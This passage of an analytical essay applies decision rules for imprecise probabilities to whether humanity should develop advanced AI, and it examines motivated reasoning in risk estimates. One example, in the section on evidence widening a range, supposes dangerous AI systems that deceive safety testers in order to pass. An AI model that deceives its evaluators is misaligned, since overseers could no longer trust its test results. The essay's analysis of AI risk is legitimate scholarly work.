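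Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure how many people this reply will persuade, partly because experts on uncertain decisions often call probabilities "unknown", as if a correct one existed. The objection has some force for p(doom), because anyone who treats the forecasters' estimates as rival hypotheses has a reason to give each at least a rough weight.

When the estimates come from several people, another argument for keeping the whole set is that averaging can link events that every forecaster considers independent. Suppose two forecasters estimate the chances that researchers will fail to control AI and that governments will fail to stop its release. One gives each failure a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Both think the failures are independent, so they put the chance of both happening at 1/9 and 4/9, which average 28 percent. Yet the average probability of each failure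 is 50 percent, and two independent failures at 50 percent would coincide only 25 percent of the time. The link implied by this difference is a flaw if the average is supposed to express what the group thinks. It makes sense for someone who is unsure which forecaster to believe, because one failure would be evidence that the pessimist is right.

### Four rules for the same range

In the running example, developing AI is worth +0.96 if the risk is 0.4 percent and −5 if it is 60 percent. Refusing is worth 0 whatever the risk. The table applies four rules for choosing from a credal set.

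| Rule | How to choose | Result for 0.4 to 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rule (Gamma-maximin or maxmin expected utility) | Take the option whose lowest expected value is highest | Refuse |
| Hurwicz rule | Take a weighted average of each option's lowest and highest expected values, and pick the highest average | Develop only if the weight on the worst case is below about 0.16 |
| Maximality | Rule out an option only if one alternative has a higher expected value at every estimate | Either is permissible |
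| E-admissibility | Permit an option only if it has the highest expected value at one estimate or more | Either is permissible |

If the whole range were below 10 percent, people should develop AI under all four rules, and if it were all above, they should refuse under all four. The choice of rule therefore matters only when the estimates that haven't been ruled out fall on both sides of the 10 percent break-even point.

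The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives the worst case a weight w, which the evidence doesn't determine, and the best case a weight 1 − w. Developing AI then scores 0.96(1 − w) − 5w, which is above 0 when w is less than 0.161. Equal weights give −2.02, so only a strong optimist would go ahead. In this example, the rule leads to the same choice as a single risk estimate of 0.4 + 59.6w percent, although the range was meant to avoid relying on a single number.

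### The worst case and the dangers of refusing

If refusing is worth exactly 0, the worst-case rule allows accepting the risk only if the highest open estimate is below 10 percent. The other estimates make no difference, so the rule would favor refusing even if a credal set contained a hundred estimates of 1 percent and one of 11 percent. Mogensen and Thorstad object to giving the most extreme estimate this much influence.

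One reason to listen to that member is that a society that is wrong about extinction can't correct its mistake. But this argument assumes that only one of the options could end in disaster. In the running example, the value of 0 for refusing already includes the deaths and dangers of a world without advanced AI, as if we knew exactly how bad they were. Suppose instead that refusing leaves an unknown probability r of some other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, which successful AI would have prevented and which is also worth −9. Refusing is then worth −9r, and 0 is now the value of a world where no such catastrophe happens.

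The rule now compares two worst cases, and it favors developing AI once the highest open value of r is large enough.

| Highest open risk from developing AI | Worst case for developing AI | Develop if the highest open risk from refusing is above |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | −0.5 | 5.6% |
| 25% | −1.5 | 16.7% |
| 60% | −5 | 55.6% |

With the original range, refusing remains the better choice unless the danger of refusing could be above 55.6 percent, which few people would believe. With the narrower ranges, the verdict depends on which pessimistic estimates we include, both for AI and for the other dangers. Someone who includes 60 percent for AI because nobody can calculate the risk also has to explain why they don't include very high figures for the other dangers for the same reason. If the evidence ruled out no probabilities, both options would have a worst case of −9 and the rule would give no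 answer.

### When everything is permissible

Under maximality, neither a pessimist nor an optimist decides alone, but the choice often stays open. *Summary* sets out an argument from Mogensen's paper *Maximal Cluelessness* about two charities. One saves a child's life for about every $5,000 by preventing malaria, and the other grants a wish to a sick child for about $7,500. The malaria charity seems much better, but saving lives also affects population size and perhaps, very slightly, the risk of human extinction, and nobody knows in which direction. If these distant effects are bad enough under some of the open probabilities, maximality permits a donor to choose either charity.

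In a comment on that summary, the philosopher Richard Y Chappell called the conclusion surely false and saw this as a reason to reject the wide ranges that lead to it. Mogensen agreed that one of his premises is probably wrong, but he is inclined to blame the rule for giving too much weight to the probabilities that make the malaria charity look bad. Another reader pointed out that the same reasoning would permit almost any choice about whether to have children, or about most public policies. A third reader warned against choosing beliefs because they lead to comfortable conclusions.

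In the running example, a government that bans advanced AI and a company that builds it could both cite maximality, but neither could use it to show that the other was wrong. Anyone defending one choice over the other needs a further reason, such as the consent of the people exposed to the risk, which Häggström thinks is required.

Maximality and E-admissibility always permit the same options when there are only two, unless the options tie. With three options, the two rules can differ. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who proposed E-admissibility, would rule out an option that isn't the best at any estimate. Suppose people could also develop a restricted AI with 40 percent of the full version's risk but only 30 percent of its benefit.

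| Risk from the full version | Full version | Restricted version | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.8 | +0.23 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 30% | −2 | −0.82 | 0 |

The restricted version is not the best option at any estimate, so E-admissibility rules it out. Maximality permits it because no single alternative is better at every estimate. The restricted version beats refusing when the risk is low and beats the full version when the risk is high.

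E-admissibility gives the better answer here, even though a compromise like this can look prudent. People could roll a die, develop the full version on a one or a two, and refuse otherwise. That gamble has a higher expected value than the restricted version at every estimate from 0.4 to 60 percent. Nobody should decide humanity's future by rolling a die, but the comparison shows that the restricted version gives up too much benefit for the safety it adds. If the die roll counts as an option, maximality also rules out the restricted version.

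### DiGiovanni and the edge of the range

A recent exchange concerns how much influence maximality gives to estimates at the edge of a credal set. Anthony DiGiovanni defends both imprecise probabilities and maximality in a series of essays on acting without knowing everything that could happen. He thinks a range is less arbitrary than a single number, but concedes that its edges are arbitrary too. A range of 45 to 65 percent, for example, could as easily be 42 to 66 or 50 to 70.

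One critic applied the range of 45 to 65 percent to the chance that pausing AI development would reduce the risk of extinction. If a pause would do as much good when it helps as harm when it backfires, supporting it is better at 65 percent and opposing it is better at 45. Maximality permits both, and also permits doing nothing. A person with this range leans toward thinking a pause would help, but has the same options as someone who puts the chance at exactly 50 percent. If the range starts just above 50 percent, maximality requires supporting a pause. The verdict can therefore depend on where someone sets the lower end of the range, which DiGiovanni himself considers vague.

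A second critic proposed a *trimmed* version of maximality, which ignores a small margin at each end of the range. Suppose the open estimates of the risk from AI run from 1 to 11 percent. Ordinary maximality permits either developing AI or refusing to. If we trim two percentage points from each end, the range becomes 3 to 9 percent and only developing AI is permissible. The critic admits that the size of the margin is arbitrary, but trimming nothing is arbitrary too.

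DiGiovanni had already answered some related objections. He thinks a rule isn't flawed just because it gives little guidance to people who want to do the most good over the whole future, since their goal is extremely ambitious. He also refuses to average the range, because this would hide our inability to choose the weights. The critic replies that trimming doesn't require averaging, and that the problem with edges also arises in everyday choices.

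The critic is right that the vague edge of a range shouldn't settle a choice alone, but this does little to justify developing AI. If the range is 0.4 to 60 percent, we would have to remove everything from 10 to 60 percent, which is most of the range, before developing AI became the only permissible option. Even in the narrow case, trimming removes the estimate that counts against going ahead. Anyone who ignores that estimate needs a reason to doubt it other than its position at the edge.

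### How a range responds to evidence

New evidence applies to every estimate in the credal set. Lowering a 60 percent estimate to 10 percent requires evidence that is 13.5 times as likely if AI will be safe as if it will cause a catastrophe. If the set also contains Yampolskiy's 99 percent, lowering that estimate to 10 percent requires evidence that is 891 times as likely. If the set contains 100 percent, no evidence can lower that estimate, a problem known as *belief inertia*. People who want research to be able to change their minds therefore can't include every probability in the set.

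Evidence can also widen a range, which is known as *dilation*. Suppose everyone agrees that the risk is 5 percent, and a new system takes a safety test. Safe systems may pass 80 percent of the time and dangerous ones 20 percent. But dangerous systems may be good at deceiving testers, and those rates could be reversed. If the system passes, the risk is about 1.3 percent on the first assumption and 17 percent on the second. If it fails, the risk is about 17 percent on the first and 1.3 percent on the second.

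Before the test, developing AI was worth +0.5 and everyone would have accepted the risk. After it, the estimates lie on both sides of break-even whatever the result. A person who follows the worst-case rule knows in advance they will refuse after the test, even if the system passes. They would do better to skip the test, which seems absurd. Waiting to learn more can therefore lose its value for people who reason from ranges, unless they have some idea how to interpret what they learn.

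### Elga's two bets

The best-known objection to imprecise probabilities is Elga's, which uses two bets. Suppose your probability for some claim ranges from 10 to 80 percent. Someone offers you bet A, which costs you $10 if the claim is true and pays $15 if it is false. Whether or not you take it, they then offer you bet B, which pays $15 if the claim is true and costs $10 if it is false.

Bet A has an expected value between −$5 and +$12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and +$10. Maximality permits you to turn down each bet. But if you take both, you are certain to gain $5, because you win $15 on one and lose $10 on the other. Elga argued that a rational person can't be free to refuse both bets, and that no sensible rule for imprecise probabilities forbids refusing both. He concluded that our probabilities should be precise. With any precise probability, at least one of the bets has a positive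 expected value.

One reply is to judge the two bets as a single plan. Taking both is worth $5 at every probability and refusing both is worth 0, so maximality applied to whole plans rules out refusing both. Elga objected that a person who cares only about expected money shouldn't let their decision on bet B depend on what they did about bet A, which is already over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chandler, and separately Sahlin and Weirich, found that a certain kind of rule for imprecise probabilities forbids refusing both bets, and that Elga acknowledged this in a correction to his paper. Bradley and Steele replied that this kind of rule has odd consequences in other cases, and they would rather defend rules that permit refusing both.

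The objection is a good reason not to judge connected choices one at a time, but a weaker reason to insist on precise probabilities. In the running example, suppose a safeguard could prevent the catastrophe for certain but would reduce the gain from successful AI from 1 to 0.5. Without the safeguard, developing AI is worth +0.96 if the risk is 0.4 percent and −5 if it is 60 percent. Adding the safeguard lowers the value by 0.46 in the first case and raises it by 5.5 in the second. If people consider the two decisions separately, maximality lets them turn down both. If they consider them together, developing AI with the safeguard is worth +0.5 at every estimate, so refusing AI is no longer permissible.

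Developing AI with a safeguard is better than refusing to develop it across the whole range of probabilities only if the safeguard prevents at least 91 percent of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Nobody has a safeguard that good. Still, a disagreement about the risk that seems impossible to resolve may matter much less when developing AI with strong safeguards is an option.

### More confidence for higher stakes

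The rules so far use the same credal set for every decision. Brian Hill, a decision theorist at HEC Paris, thinks the set should grow with the stakes. In *Confidence and decision* (2013), he imagines a regional governor deciding whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. Experts disagree somewhat, but the governor takes 1 in 100,000 as a reasonable upper limit on the chance that the fumes reach the fields, and approves the factory. After that project falls through, the next proposal is to grow genetically modified maize. Its pollen is as likely to reach the fields as the fumes were, but both the benefits and the possible damage are a thousand times greater.

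Multiplying the gain and the loss by a thousand leaves the break-even probability unchanged. A governor who uses expected value, or the worst-case rule with a fixed set of probabilities, must therefore make the same decision about both projects. Hill thinks the governor can reasonably approve the factory and reject the maize, because an estimate can be reliable enough for a small decision but not for a large one.

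He illustrates this with an urn of a million balls. The governor knows for certain that at most 10,000 of them are red, and advisers estimate that at most ten are. A small bet pays $10,000 if the ball is blue and loses $1 million if it is red. If the governor relies on the advisers' estimate, the bet has an expected value of at least $9,989.90. A large bet pays $10 million if the ball is blue and loses $1 billion if it is red. For the large bet, the governor relies only on the certain knowledge that at most 1 percent of the balls are red, so the expected value could be as low as −$100,000.

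Hill's model has three parts. The first is a series of nested sets of probabilities, with larger sets representing greater confidence. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill 2019) compares them to circles of scientists, with a few leading experts at the center and the whole scientific community on the outside. A claim that everyone in the outer circle accepts deserves more confidence than one that only the inner circle agrees on. The second part, the *cautiousness coefficient*, determines which set a person uses for a decision with given stakes. The third is a rule for making the decision using that set, and the 2013 paper uses the worst-case rule.

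Suppose someone's best guess is a 3 percent risk from AI. They are fairly confident that the risk is between 1 and 8 percent, but highly confident only that it is between 0.4 and 60 percent. For a small business gamble with the same estimates and the same ratio of loss to gain, the narrower range might be good enough. The lowest expected value in that range is +0.2, so they should go ahead. For a decision that could end humanity, they should use the wider range, where the lowest expected value is −5, and refuse. On this approach, a best guess of a few percent doesn't justify accepting the risk unless they are also highly confident that the risk is below 10 percent.

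This fits how people behave in other areas. Hill mentions an investor who buys shares in the maker of a controversial new vaccine but won't let his daughter take it. He holds the same view of the vaccine in both decisions, but demands more confidence for the one that matters more to him.

The weak point is the cautiousness coefficient, which expresses an attitude. Two people with the same evidence and the same values could therefore choose different sets and reach opposite verdicts. Extinction also calls for a set close to the widest, where Hill's approach has the same trouble as the worst-case rule. If refusing could also end in catastrophe, the stakes of refusing are just as high, and its dangers need an equally wide range of probabilities. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, also develops a version without the worst-case rule, in which a person whose confidence is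 too low for the stakes has no settled preference. This version describes many people's position on AI quite well, but gives them no guidance on what to do.

### Good enough at most estimates

Analysts who advise on water supplies, energy and climate often have no reliable probabilities, so some look for options that do reasonably well in many futures. In one such study, Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, technology subsidies and a combination of the two under 1,611 sets of assumptions. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) defines the general method, *robust satisficing*, as deciding what result would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances.

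Mogensen and Thorstad adapt this to credal sets. An option's score is the share of probabilities in the set at which its expected value is good enough, and the rule selects the option with the highest score. Under this rule, no single estimate can decide the result, as they complain one can under the other rules.

We need a standard for "good enough" to apply their version to the running example. In the table, we measure shares of the range by length, so the part from 10 to 20 percent counts as much as the part from 50 to 60.

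| Lowest value that is good enough | Share of the range where developing AI is good enough | Share where refusing is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 33% | 100% |
| 0 | 16% | 100% |
| +0.5 | 8% | 0% |

If the standard is 0 or lower, refusing to develop advanced AI wins easily. If it is above 0, refusing never meets it, so developing AI wins even though it meets the standard in only a small part of the range. The decision therefore depends on whether a world without advanced AI is good enough, which is a question about values. Mogensen and Thorstad favor a fixed standard tied to avoiding catastrophe, and such a standard favors refusing. Someone who finds today's level of disease and death unacceptable would set a higher standard and choose to develop AI.

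They prefer robust satisficing to an older method, in which each open probability counts as a vote for only the option that is best according to it. They object that similar options can split the vote under the older method. Suppose 60 percent of the votes favor a policy that combines a carbon tax with a subsidy, and 40 percent favor the tax alone. If there are two combined policies that differ only in the size of the subsidy, each may get 30 percent, and the tax alone wins. Robust satisficing avoids this because each probability can count as a vote for every option that is good enough.

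Both methods have to measure shares of a credal set, which can be done in more than one way. If we measure by length, developing AI is the best option in 16 percent of the range from 0.4 to 60 percent. If we measure by ratios, so that the part from 1 to 2 percent counts as much as the part from 10 to 20, it is the best option in 64 percent. This change reverses the older method's verdict. Choosing a measure looks very much like giving the estimates weights, a worry Mogensen and Thorstad take seriously. Their possible answer is the one they gave to Savage, that a credal set isn't a list of candidates for the true probability. Mogensen later wrote that the two of them "weren't especially sold on" rules of this kind.

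### Planners who distrust their estimates

Governments have to make this kind of decision on behalf of people who disagree. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, points out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis depends on probabilities that analysts can estimate with reasonable confidence. He says they often can't do this for possible catastrophes such as runaway AI, and warns that leaving such catastrophes out could seriously distort the results.

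The economic models of AI risk described earlier include an aversion to risk, but not to unknown odds. The planner in Growiec and Prettner's model, for example, would treat a guessed 0.2 percent risk the same as one based on long records. Economists call a dislike of unknown odds *ambiguity aversion*, and it can lower the acceptable risk even when people's values stay the same.

Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, begins by asking how a policymaker should regulate AI when experts disagree about whether it will bring medical progress, unemployment or extinction. The planner in the model wants to maximize everyone's welfare but fears that all the experts' beliefs may be distorted. Mudekereza proves that, under certain conditions, the planner adopts one individual's belief and ignores every weighted average of the beliefs. The planner does this because they regard such an average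 as a statistical artifact that explains less than any of the beliefs in it.

A planner like this would act on one of the five forecasters' estimates and never on the average, so the verdict would depend on whose estimate the planner adopted. Averaging becomes possible again under other conditions, which include that people have different tastes and that at least some of them share a belief. The paper uses AI only as its opening example and applies its results to medical treatment, asset prices and the wider economy. The proof also requires that the planner dislike mixtures, and someone who is unsure which forecaster is right has little reason to dislike them.

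The paper's framework includes a simpler rule from the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, which shows how distrust of an estimate affects the break-even probability. The planner starts with one estimate, then calculates an option's expected value at every possible probability and adds a penalty that grows with the distance from the estimate. The option's score is the lowest total. The penalty per unit of distance is k, and a small k means the planner has little trust in the estimate.

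Suppose the estimate is a 3 percent risk and k is 5. The lowest total for developing AI comes at a risk of 18.6 percent, where its expected value is −0.86 and the penalty is 0.98. The score is +0.12, so the planner just accepts the risk. In the running example, the break-even estimate is

p = (1 − e^(−1/k)) / (e^(9/k) − e^(−1/k))

| Penalty k | Highest acceptable estimate |
|---|---|
| Unlimited (complete trust) | 10% |
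| 10 | 6.1% |
| 5 | 3.5% |
| 2 | 0.44% |

Two people could agree that their best estimate is 3 percent, and that catastrophe is nine times as bad as success is good, and still disagree about whether to go ahead because one uses a k of 5 and the other uses 2. They can't settle this with a measurement, because k reflects how wrong each person thinks the estimate might be and how much that worries them.

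## Checking whether the estimate was chosen to fit the verdict

Someone can decide whether the risk from AI is acceptable and then look for numbers to support that verdict. The published estimates make this easy because using them requires four choices: which forecasters to cite, which event to count as a catastrophe, how to pool the estimates and where to set the break-even probability. Each choice can look reasonable even if all four favor the verdict the person wanted.

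The five forecasters put the risk at 0.4, 2, 5, 20 and 60 percent. If we drop the highest estimate as an outlier, the median is 3.5 percent, the geometric mean of odds gives 3.1 percent and the arithmetic mean is 6.9 percent, all below the 10 percent break-even in the running example. If we drop the lowest estimate instead, the same methods give 12.5, 12.4 and 21.8 percent, all above it.

The choice of event can matter just as much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 3 percent and the risk of a broader AI catastrophe at 12 percent. A supporter of AI can cite the first figure and an opponent the second, and both will be quoting the same experts correctly.

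### Nine combinations

Suppose we keep all five forecasters and use the earlier pooled figures of 5, 6.5 and 17.5 percent. Suppose also that people can defend break-even probabilities of 3, 10 and 30 percent.

| Pooled risk | Break-even 3% | Break-even 10% | Break-even 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 5% | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| Geometric mean of odds, 6.5% | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| Arithmetic mean, 17.5% | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |

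Five of the nine combinations lead to acceptance and four to refusal, so anyone who reports only one combination can support either verdict with correct arithmetic.

The count of five to four is not a reason to accept the risk, because it depends on which break-evens we include. If we added break-evens of 20 and 40 percent, 11 of 15 combinations would lead to acceptance, but only 5 of 15 would if we added 1 and 2 percent instead. The combinations also aren't equally good, since the arithmetic mean suits forecasters with rival views better than the median does.

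A more useful check is to see which choice changes the verdict. At a break-even of 3 percent, all three pooled figures lead to refusal, and at 30 percent they all lead to acceptance. The pooling rule changes the verdict only at 10 percent. Two people who argue about how to average the estimates may therefore be arguing about the wrong thing if one thinks catastrophe is 32 times as bad as success is good and the other thinks it is little more than twice as bad.

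### Liking a technology and judging its risks

People can end up with convenient numbers without meaning to. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) point out in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that the benefits and risks of real technologies tend to rise together, because societies usually ban things that are dangerous and useless. But people who think a technology has great benefits tend to think its risks are low. The researchers' explanation is that people base both judgments on an overall good or bad feeling about the technology, a shortcut they call the *affect heuristic*.

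In their first study, 54 psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, from bicycles to nuclear power plants. About half had roughly five seconds for each rating, which should have made them rely more on their feelings, and the rest had no time limit. For most items, students who gave higher benefit ratings tended to give lower risk ratings. The average correlation was −0.37 for the students in a hurry and −0.12 for the others, where −1 would mean the two ratings always moved in opposite directions. When the researchers instead calculated the correlation across each student's ratings of the different items, the gap between the groups was smaller (−0.45 against −0.33) and only borderline statistically significant.

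The second study tested whether changing people's judgment of a technology's risks would change their judgment of its benefits, and vice versa. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text didn't mention any benefits.

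Many individual answers did not follow this pattern. The texts moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45 percent of cases, moved the opposite way in 23 percent and stayed the same in 31 percent.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the second study with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about high benefits lowered their rating of the risk by an average of 0.62 points, and people who read about high risks lowered their rating of the benefits by an average of 1.01 points. But reading that the benefits were low did not raise people's ratings of the risk. Efendic and colleagues caution that neither their study nor the original shows that feelings are the cause, since people may infer one rating from the other.

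An effect like this would distort both sides of a break-even calculation. Suppose someone would calmly put the risk from AI at 9 percent, the gain from success at 1 and the loss from catastrophe at 9. The risk is then just below the break-even point of 10 percent. If they start to like AI, they might put the gain at 1.5 and the risk at 6 percent, and break-even rises to about 14 percent. If they start to dislike it, they might put the gain at 0.5 and the risk at 12 percent, and break-even falls to about 5 percent. In both cases the verdict seems to have a comfortable margin only because their feeling about AI changed.

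### When moral views shape factual beliefs

Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, studied a similar effect of moral views. They argue that when the act that seems right is not the one with the best results, people often resolve the conflict by changing their beliefs about the results.

*Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, describes research in which more than 1,500 people answered questions about capital punishment, embryonic stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching high school students about condoms. They said how right or wrong each practice was in itself, whatever its consequences, and then estimated its costs and benefits. On all four issues, people who thought the practice was more wrong in itself also expected it to do less good and more harm.

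This pattern might only mean that people judge acts by their consequences. To rule that out, the researchers asked people for their views on capital punishment before and after they read an essay either for or against it. The essay argued that capital punishment is right or wrong in itself and gave no information about its effects. People who read the essay against it became more likely to believe that innocent people would be executed and less likely to believe that it prevents crime. The essay in favor had the opposite effect.

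Something similar could happen with AI. Häggström's demand for the world's consent is a reason to object to superintelligence even if the risk is small, but it isn't evidence about how an AI system will behave. Still, someone who finds it convincing may start to find high estimates of the risk more believable, and someone who thinks it is wrong to deny sick people a cure may do the same with low estimates.

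Many people wouldn't see fitting the estimate to the verdict as a mistake. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things that the evidence did not support. In an expected-value calculation, though, moral concerns already affect the values, so letting them affect the probability as well counts them twice. Suppose someone puts the risk at 0.5 percent, values a good outcome at +1, and considers catastrophe so terrible that they value it at −99 instead of −9. Developing AI is then worth 0.995 − 0.495 = +0.5. If they also raise the risk to 2 percent because extinction would be so terrible, the value falls to 0.98 − 1.98 = −1, which reverses the verdict without any new evidence about AI.

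### What this means for AI experts

None of these experiments tested AI researchers or collected estimates of the probability of extinction. A change of 0.6 points on a ten-point scale can't be converted into percentage points of p(doom). The participants also gave quick answers or read a single short text, while many AI experts have thought about the question for years.

Careful thought may reduce the bias. When the Australian students had unlimited time, the link between low risk and high benefit was statistically significant for only 2 of the 23 items, compared with 13 for the students in a hurry. But knowing a lot about a subject may not help. Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'* reports that Liu and Ditto found people with strong moral convictions were more likely to cite facts that fit their moral position if they considered themselves well informed. In a University of Chicago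 dissertation, Cao (2026) found that moral conviction made people more confident in their factual judgments without making them more accurate. People who feel well informed aren't necessarily experts, so these results don't show how biased AI researchers are, but they are a reason not to treat confidence as a sign of accuracy.

### Motives on both sides

Some people have reasons to want a low estimate. Employees of AI companies may own shares or hope for promotion, and many other people want the cures AI might bring. Häggström suspects that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to press ahead more for glory and ambition than for money. He also warns that high intelligence does not reliably protect people from motivated reasoning.

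Opponents of AI have motives too, in their case to give high estimates. Campaigns can raise money more easily if the danger seems great, and researchers who study it need funding. People whose friends all expect disaster may find it awkward to disagree.

Finding a motive for an estimate proves very little because it is so easy to do. Some people took Hubinger's figure for fear marketing before Anthropic's stock-market listing. If he had said 0.1 percent, they could have accused him of protecting the listing. A link between people's jobs and their estimates wouldn't prove bias either, because their estimates may have influenced which jobs they took. Someone who thinks the risk is small is more willing to work for an AI company, and someone who thinks it is large is more willing to campaign against one.

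An estimate can be biased and still be right. Suppose we think the risk is equally likely to be above or below break-even, and we ask an assessor who is right 80 percent of the time. If she calls the risk acceptable, we should be 80 percent confident that it is. If she would have called it acceptable whatever the evidence, her answer gives us no information and we should stay at 50 percent. If we thought before she answered that there was an even chance she was biased in this way, we should be 60 percent confident. Suspecting bias can remove some or all of the support her answer gave, but it can't make the opposite answer more likely than it was before we asked. If she calls the risk unacceptable, we should be 80 percent confident that she is right, because an assessor with that bias would never have said so.

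Better evidence of bias comes from how people treat the numbers. It is suspicious if someone's estimate changes when they change jobs but learn nothing new, if they give different figures to different audiences, or if they demand much stronger evidence for one verdict than for the other. It is slightly suspicious if all four of their choices favor the same verdict. If each choice were a coin toss, all four would favor acceptance only 1 time in 16, but one view of how AI works can provide good reasons for several of the choices.

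The space shuttle is a good example of how to criticize an estimate. After the Challenger disaster, physicist Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986) reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The high figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. The managers had an obvious motive, but Feynman also gave a reason to doubt their number. If it were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He allowed that the managers might have sincerely believed it, which would mean they had hardly been talking to their own engineers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, close to the engineers' figure. There is no such record for AI, so critics of a p(doom) have to rely even more on the reasons behind it.

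Häggström also criticizes Amodei's reasons for doubting predictions of disaster based on instrumental convergence. One reason Amodei gives is that people who don't build AI systems every day misjudge how often neat theories turn out wrong. Häggström replies that if Amodei's experience shows these predictions will fail, he should explain exactly how. That would be a fair request even if Amodei had nothing to gain from AI.

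### Five checks

Asking people whether they are biased is of little use, because biased people can be sincere. Procedures that make the estimates harder to adjust are more useful. People can get around all of these procedures, but they usually leave signs when they do.

People should set the threshold for acceptable risk before they see the estimates. In the three hiring studies in *Constructed Criteria*, participants chose between men and women for jobs associated with one sex. They tended to decide that the job required whatever qualifications the applicant of the favored sex happened to have. When they committed to the criteria before learning the applicants' sex, the discrimination disappeared.

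Setting the threshold before hearing an estimate is harder with AI, because many people have already heard one and can choose a threshold to suit it. We can make that more difficult by asking how many successes would make up for one catastrophe and calculating the threshold from the answer. Someone who has fitted the threshold to the estimate will often put it just above their preferred estimate, be unable to justify it by their values, or raise it when the estimate rises. Feynman noticed that the criteria for certifying shuttles as ready to fly often became gradually less strict. With AI, a dated record of the threshold would show whether it had been loosened in the same way.

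Next, people should name the published figure that would reverse their verdict. *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019) suggests that committing to an interpretation of evidence before seeing it may make people less likely to reinterpret it to fit what they already believe. Suppose someone accepted the risk in 2023 because the median in AI Impacts' survey was 5 percent, and said that 8 percent would change their mind. The next survey gave 10 percent, so by their own statement they should now refuse. If they switched to the superforecasters' 0.38 percent instead, anyone who had kept the earlier statement would notice. If they had originally named a figure that no survey was likely to produce, such as 90 percent, it would not match the break-even probability that follows from their values.

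The people who estimate the risk should not be the people who decide whether to take it. The estimators should write down a probability and the decision-makers a threshold, each without knowing the other's number. Having separate engineers and managers did not help at NASA, because the managers relied on their own figure. A company can also get around this check by choosing estimators whose views it already knows, or by making their careers depend on the answer. To tell whether the estimate was really independent, we need to know who appointed and paid the estimators, whether they could publish without permission, and whether the final decision used their number. Independent estimators can also have motives of their own, so a panel of only safety campaigners would be no better than a panel of only shareholders.

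Anyone who publishes a verdict should also report every reasonable combination of inputs, as in the table of nine. But they still decide what is reasonable, and can fill the table with thresholds that favor one side. Nearly identical rows are a sign of this, and so is leaving out a well-known estimate without explanation.

Reporting all the combinations can also show which conclusions don't depend on the disputed choices. In Growiec and Prettner's model, whether to develop AI depends on how risk-averse people are, but the planner would pay a great deal to reduce extinction risk either way. The case for spending much more on safety is therefore less vulnerable to a convenient choice of model than the verdict on whether to develop AI.

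The strictest check is to let a verdict's opponents choose the inputs. In the table of nine, an opponent of AI would pick a break-even of 3 percent, and acceptance would fail under every pooling rule. A supporter would pick 30 percent, and refusal would fail under every pooling rule. Neither verdict passes this check, because each depends on a judgment about values that the other side rejects. The two sides could instead agree on a threshold first and let opponents choose only the pooled estimate. At a threshold of 10 percent, acceptance would still fail, because an opponent could use the arithmetic mean.

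People can weaken this check by inviting an opponent who mostly agrees with them, or by rejecting every inconvenient input as unreasonable. Other critics will usually say so if the opponent doesn't represent them, and a written reason for each rejected input lets readers judge whether the same standard applied to both sides. Opponents can also abuse the role by insisting on absurd figures, so they should have to give reasons too. Even when both sides act in good faith, they may still disagree at the end, as the forecasters in the adversarial collaboration did, but they may learn which input they disagree about.

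### Developers who state high risks and continue

A low estimate would be convenient for AI developers, yet some of them, like Hubinger, give high ones. Axios reports that Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, has put the risk as high as 20 percent, and that Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. Why would people who believe this keep building AI, or help run a company that does?

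Someone who puts the risk at 25 percent and thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as success is good should value developing AI at −1.5, counting success as 1. If they go ahead anyway, they may be inconsistent, and the estimate may have no influence on what they do. We could ask what they would do if they put the risk at 2 percent, and at 60 percent. If they would continue in both cases, they have some other reason for continuing, and we can learn little from the estimate about whether they think the risk is worth taking.

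Developers may instead have a high threshold for acceptable risk. Continuing at a 25 percent risk makes sense if catastrophe is less than three times as bad as success is good. Bostrom's calculations of life expectancy give thresholds well above 25 percent, so this position can be coherent. But those who hold it should say so, because they are exposing other people to the risk, and many of those people would set a much lower threshold.

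Amodei's phrase "really, really badly" may also cover outcomes much less serious than extinction. Suppose his 25 percent consisted of a 5 percent chance of extinction, worth −9, and a 20 percent chance of lesser disasters, worth −1. Developing AI would then be worth 0.75 − 0.45 − 0.20 = +0.10. We can't tell whether he is being inconsistent until we know which outcomes he means.

The third explanation, which Coxon attributed to people at Anthropic, is that others would build AI anyway and would be less careful. Suppose the risk is 25 percent if a careful company continues and 27 percent if it stops while its rivals continue. With the values in the example, the outcome for humanity is worth −1.5 if the company continues and −1.7 if it stops alone. Continuing is better, though both are much worse than nobody building AI, which is worth 0.

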